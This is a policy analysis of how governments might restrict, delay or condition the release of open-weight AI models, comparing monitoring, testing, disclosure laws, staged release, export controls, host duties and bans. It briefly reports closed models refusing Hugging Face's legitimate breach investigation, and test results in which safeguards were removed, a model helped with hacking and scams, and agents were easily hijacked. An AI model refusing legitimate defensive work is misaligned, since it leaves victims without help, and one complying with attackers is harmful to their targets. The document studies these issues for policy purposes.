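Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and other open models to investigate the July 2026 break-in because closed models refused to help, and its investigators could not wait for a provider to decide that they were trustworthy. A request to analyze an intruder's code can look much like a request to write it, so a safeguard strict enough to hinder criminals may also hinder their victims.

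This is the clearest example so far of an open model helping defenders with work that closed models would not do. But it is a single case, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims. A hospital's IT staff would have more trouble setting up a large open model during an attack. Closed providers could also meet this need by approving defenders in advance to use a less restricted model, which would weaken the argument for giving such a model to everyone.

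Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is uncertain. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender must guard every way in. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term, but the poll recorded opinions rather than what happened to victims. AISI sees a more limited benefit for defenders in the lag between closed and open models. For a few months, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers can download something equally capable. That benefit depends on open models staying behind, so it is as much a reason to delay some releases as to make them.

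The benefit of open weights to researchers is easier to demonstrate. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. AISI needs open weights for some of its work on how models work internally. Most of this research could use a model somewhat behind the frontier, but researchers could not then study flaws that appear only in the most capable models.

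### What monitoring catches

Criminals also use closed models, and some of them are caught. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts over possible work on biological weapons. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, but it doesn't show how often, because Anthropic can't count the accounts it missed. A banned customer may also have learned something useful before losing access, and could then continue with an open model. This is a real drawback of open release, since it makes bans from closed services less effective. How much less effective depends on whether the open model can do the remaining work.

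Disclosures like this one also distort comparisons between open and closed models. Closed providers can see misuse and sometimes publish what they see, so a list of known incidents will include many involving closed models. This does not show that criminals prefer closed models.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Model altered to be dangerous, against o3 and three open models | Below or about level with o3 in biology; no real gain in hacking | OpenAI tested its own model, with no human users |
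| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks; about 1.4 times the success at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | Few people finished, and the models date from mid-2025 |
| Study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Novices with AI against novices with the internet only | 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks | No laboratory work |
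| Reflection AI | Ten novices with Beam, ten with K3 | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6; 17 of 20 scored zero | No group without a model, and one person produced most of the difference |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against earlier closed models | Open models four to seven months behind in hacking | Simulated network without active defenders |
| CAISI and AISI | K3 against GLM-5.2 and leading American models | Step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 and 28.5 | Preliminary, with the American models' safeguards off |
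| O'Brien and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance* | Small models trained with and without dangerous biology documents | Filtered models knew less and resisted retraining | Models could still use dangerous facts that a user supplied |

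## Ways to restrict, delay or condition release

Without banning open weights, governments can study released models, require tests, delay a release, or put duties on the companies that host the files. The lighter measures burden less speech, but developers can more easily ignore them. All of these measures are weaker against foreign developers, who can post weights from places where American and European officials have little power.

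### Monitoring

In 2023 President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study models with widely available weights. NTIA then held the consultation in which several groups raised the First Amendment. In July 2024 it reported that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if necessary, possibly by limiting access to some models.

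President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI still does some of this work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since that month. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that in CAISI's 2025 tests, outsiders could hijack agents built on DeepSeek far more easily than those built on two American closed models. A business choosing a model should care about these results, but they matter less for judging what a determined criminal could do, since he can remove the refusals from an American open model too.

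The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would make some monitoring compulsory. According to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, threats to Americans' data, and usefulness for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department would publish its findings with a comparison to American open models, and help those models win users. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 27 August. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

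*GT Voice*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard because they promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some merit when it comes to weapons. An American model that could help a novice obtain a pathogen would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, yet the risk assessments that Evans's office describes cover only foreign adversaries' models.

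Monitoring hardly burdens speech, because everyone remains free to publish. It can address any harm that testers know how to look for. But if they examine a model only after people have copied it, their findings can affect only later releases.

### Testing before release

In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June then called for a general framework, which officials showed to industry on 4 August but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a framework under which a developer may voluntarily give the government a model for a 30-day review before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and logs record who does. Fortune's *Washington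 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials want models that are nearly ready for launch.

The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and officials have not clearly defined either condition. Its terms do not restrict open models after release. The government therefore tests models that developers could still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody could recall. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

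In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says the framework was never suited to Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. It works because American companies want the government's goodwill, which matters little to a Chinese laboratory. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than Chinese competition. That would explain the exemption but not justify it on safety grounds.

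Voluntary testing before release raises few free speech problems unless officials punish companies that decline. It could detect dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, provided the testers remove an open model's safeguards first. Thirty days is long enough for automated hacking tests, but probably not for a laboratory trial. A developer whose model fails may still release the weights.

### What California, New York and Europe require

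Legislators have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on any new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, before or when they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not let the state stop a release, but its requirements apply to open weights, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

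SB 53 also contains a version of marginal risk. It disregards danger from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can cite a textbook as an existing source of the information, but not another company's model. This helps answer the ratchet objection, because developers cannot use one model's release to justify releasing the next.

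New York legislators first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties much like California's, which take effect in January 2027. A developer that releases open weights must therefore disclose its plans and report incidents, but it doesn't need permission to publish the weights.

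Federal law may replace both, along with a frontier safety law in Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. By December, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

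Disclosure laws burden speech by compelling it. Courts usually accept rules that make businesses state uncontroversial facts, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to summarize laboratory results should be easier to defend. However, disclosure alone does not stop a company from describing a serious risk honestly and then publishing the weights.

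The EU AI Act is more lenient towards open developers, but stricter at the frontier. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. They are exempt if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it makes some users negotiate a separate commercial agreement, so K3 would probably not be exempt.

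The exemption also ends for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice concentrates on safeguards before release and warnings to later users, because developers of open models can hardly monitor misuse afterwards. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would do little about copies on other people's computers. On paper, these rules cover any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers.

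### Staged release

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to write fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse up to that point.

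The delay gave researchers nine months to study a model that turned out to be fairly harmless. It is hard to say whether OpenAI had been too cautious, since careful staging is also meant to make a release uneventful. Competitors can shorten such a delay. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

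OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not withdraw a version once it was posted. A developer today can instead start with forms of access that it can withdraw. It could offer the model as a service, then let selected outsiders fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if neither step reveals serious danger. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before it released the weights. That is little time to find misuse and respond to it, especially after a company has promised a release date.

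Staged release works best against harms that appear early and often, such as fraud, because the developer can watch people attempt them before it releases the weights. A patient attacker would wait until the weights are out. The developer should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop, or the stages will only delay a release it has already chosen. The First Amendment does not limit a delay the developer imposes on itself, but a court could treat even a short delay imposed by the government as a prior restraint.

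### Access for researchers and defenders

Structured access gives selected people more access than ordinary customers have, without releasing the weights publicly. A hospital's security team might use a model with fewer refusals, or an interpretability researcher might examine the weights on the developer's computers. This addresses two harms of keeping a model closed: defenders fall behind attackers, and nobody outside the company can check the developer's claims.

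Congress has considered a bill that would require AI companies to give developers of open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Much of the world's software depends on code these developers maintain, so each repair could protect many users, including people who have never used AI.

The government created a different kind of structured access in June 2026. Two weeks after it forced Fable and Mythos offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It is also unclear whom officials will trust with early access under the August framework, or whether any foreign government could qualify. A list like this favours large, well-connected institutions. If officials left out researchers who had criticised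 them, those researchers would have a serious First Amendment complaint.

The measure is also too slow for an emergency such as the Hugging Face break-in, unless the provider has already vetted the defenders. Every institution that holds a copy of the weights is another place from which someone could steal them.

### Releasing older models

A developer could keep its best model closed and publish it a year later, when stronger models exist and defenders have had time to prepare. In the invented epidemic example, a release adds $5 billion of expected harm a year, so waiting six months would avoid $2.5 billion of it. If defenders used that time to cut the added harm by 40%, they would prevent another $2 billion of harm in every later year. If a rival published an equally capable model after four months, however, the wait would avoid only about $1.7 billion in total.

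The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that the leading laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get an antitrust safe harbor they want, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without facing antitrust suits. The Institute attributes much of the demand for Chinese models to irregular American releases, which developers cannot plan around. It also notes that the leading laboratories do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

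The Institute concedes that the published models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose a company's secrets, and that few models may meet all three conditions. These conditions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can be better than its Chinese rivals at programming or office work without being better at biology. Such a model would attract users while adding little danger. It is harder to make a model better at these tasks without also making it better at hacking.

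The bargain burdens speech much less than a licence would, because a company could refuse it. But the evaluation has to be able to stop a release. If a company lost its antitrust protection whenever it held back a dangerous model, the bargain would push it to publish. The safe harbor might also help when two developers would each release because the other will, if Congress let them agree to wait. Its drafters would have to make sure that the developers were waiting for safety reasons and not to keep prices high.

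### Thresholds and licences

Most of these measures need a way to decide which models they cover. The number of calculations used in training is easy to count before release, but it predicts danger poorly. A small model distilled from a dangerous one might also be dangerous and still fall below any limit on training calculations. Revenue is a worse guide for open weights, since a company with little revenue can publish a file that anyone in the world can use.

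A capability threshold depends on what the model can help someone do. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It counted only harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Tse and colleagues propose two levels, with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that trigger closer attention. They set lower triggers for open weights to account for the lack of monitoring.

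Companies already use their own thresholds, but Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A common threshold would prevent this. But with better tools or further training, a model could exceed the threshold a year after passing the test, and nobody could recall the released weights. Developers of open weights therefore need a margin of safety, and the size of that margin is partly a guess.

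A threshold becomes a licensing rule when developers above it need permission to publish. No American law now requires such permission for weights. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Lau and colleagues expect the new Democratic majorities in Congress to take AI policy seriously. Licensing can stop a release that would help someone cause an epidemic, which no disclosure rule can do, but it also burdens speech more than the measures above. If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing rule would need *Freedman*'s safeguards or similar ones, and a justification strong enough to survive judicial scrutiny. A slow or politically motivated agency could delay harmless models for months.

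### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends a sensitive item abroad or gives it to a foreigner in the United States. But the American regulations generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has published, and posting it on a public website counts as publishing. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a weights file to one foreign customer, but not to post the same file publicly.

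In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises the rule's broad exclusion for publicly released weights, which left most open development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which was sensible because protecting a model's weights achieves little when people can download a better model. The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule that May, and the former official Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration does not enforce the controls on models.

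The US government then used export powers against Anthropic in June 2026. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, which is correct apart from the unenforced rule. The order came as an unpublished letter, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that export rules assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another, so they fit a constantly available chatbot badly. They would fit a weights file much better, but the exclusion for published material takes the file out of the regulations as soon as it appears online, and the June order did not change that.

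The government could narrow the exclusion to require developers to get a licence before posting certain weights. That would in effect be a licence to publish, and developers would cite Bernstein's legal challenge to export controls on encryption.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Advanced chips are the most plausible chokepoint because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, and restricting their sale burdens hardly any speech. CNAS says Chinese developers get around the existing controls by smuggling chips and using data centres in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this use of foreign data centres, which had let Chinese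 developers rent computing power on chips they could not buy.

Washington has not pursued this policy consistently. By May 2026 the same department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Even strict controls would only delay the next foreign model, including its harmless uses as much as its dangerous ones. Just Security argues that controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI while open weights and the skills to adapt them spread globally. But a year's delay could still be worthwhile to someone worried about an epidemic, even if it didn't affect who leads.

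### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Officials could also act against the companies that store the files and run the models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. No host could honestly guarantee the security of a model with trillions of parameters, so the rule might have amounted to a ban.

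A narrower duty would require hosts to remove a particular model after a court or agency had found it too dangerous. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing one weight changes the hash, so finding altered copies would take more work. Cloud providers could check who was renting enough servers to run K3 or a larger model.

Duties on hosts and cloud providers work better against careless and poorly equipped wrongdoers than against professionals, who can use foreign hosts or share files directly. They also do little about models small enough to run on a home computer. Hosts facing penalties would probably remove some lawful models to be safe, just as the Supreme Court in *Smith v. California* expected booksellers to hold back lawful books. Cloud providers would have to look more closely at customers who have good reasons for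 privacy. A duty that began only after a public finding about a particular model would reduce both the removal of lawful models and the scrutiny of customers.

### Whether a ban could work

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the law forbids. If it forbids publishing the weights, the government could enforce it against large American developers, which are few and well known. If it forbids hosting them, the government could enforce it against the main websites and cloud companies. If it forbids having or running them, the law would be nearly impossible to enforce against people at home without intrusive searches, and it would make criminals of a great many harmless users.

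Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports outlawing models that have failed safety assessments. It compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. A law can indeed be useful without stopping everyone, but smugglers have to carry each gun across a border, whereas one leaked file can supply every criminal who wants it. A ban would therefore work best if it stopped the developer before anyone downloaded the model.

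Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models, arguing that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. The comparison is a good argument against a ban meant to protect American companies, but it is less relevant to a ban on a model that could help someone make a weapon, where higher prices would be a minor drawback.

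A president acting alone could not easily ban Chinese weights. Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers, and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A court would have to decide whether weights are informational, which is close to the question of whether they are speech. If weights are speech, a ban on all open models would almost certainly restrict too much speech, since most of these models add no serious danger. A ban on one model that had failed a good test would be far easier to defend.

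### Foreign weights

A strict American rule might not restrict the most capable open models, because most of them are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. By mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, according to the National Law Review. If Congress stopped an American company from publishing a model no more dangerous than GLM-5.2, criminals could do as much harm with GLM-5.2, and legitimate users would have one more reason to choose a Chinese model.

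The best closed American models are still ahead of any open model, so publishing their weights would give attackers capabilities they cannot yet download from China. Judging by AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, a ban on publishing those weights would probably keep the additional hacking capabilities from attackers for several months. After that, the government should lift the ban for any model that adds little to what foreign developers have released.

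Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. American models with better safeguards could replace Chinese ones in many businesses, which would reduce accidents and some casual misuse. But criminals could still use whichever model suited them best.

The foreign-model problem would shrink if China also restricted its most dangerous models, and it may. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. CNAS (2026) cites a report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed curbs on overseas access, up to a ban on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October Beijing proposed export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as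 a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, not that it is doing so.

Beijing's aims are partly commercial and military, and a model it does not release could still help its army. But neither Beijing nor Washington gains from giving a terrorist the means to start an epidemic, so an agreement on models' biological abilities seems more realistic than one on open weights in general. It would have to include other countries as their developers caught up. Without such an agreement, a national rule delays the spread of the most advanced models but has little effect on less advanced ones.

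| Option | Burden on speech | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Almost none | Cannot undo a release, but can inform the next one | Any model that testers can download |
| Testing and disclosure | Low if voluntary; some compelled speech if required | The developer can still hold the model back after a bad result | Mostly domestic developers; on paper, any that supply Europe |
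| Staged release | None if voluntary; a temporary restraint if required | Every step before publication of the weights | Developers that agree or must obey |
| Structured access | Low, unless officials choose users unfairly | Developers can end hosted access, but not recall leaked copies | Approved researchers and defenders |
| Delayed release of older models | Low if the developer agrees | The developer can extend the wait until it publishes | Participating developers, until a rival publishes |
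| Capability threshold | Depends on what happens above it | Officials can change the threshold, but not recall models that passed | Whichever developers the law covers |
| Licensing | High | A refused release can go ahead later; an approved one is permanent | Domestic developers |
| Export controls | Low for chips; high for publishing weights | Officials can lift the controls, but not recall published weights | Chip buyers abroad; American developers if officials narrow the exclusion for published material |
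| Duties on hosts and clouds | Moderate, because hosts may remove too much | Hosts can restore files, but private copies remain either way | Large hosts, including for foreign weights |
| Ban | Highest | Congress can repeal it, but cannot recover earlier copies | Known developers and hosts; hardly anyone at home |
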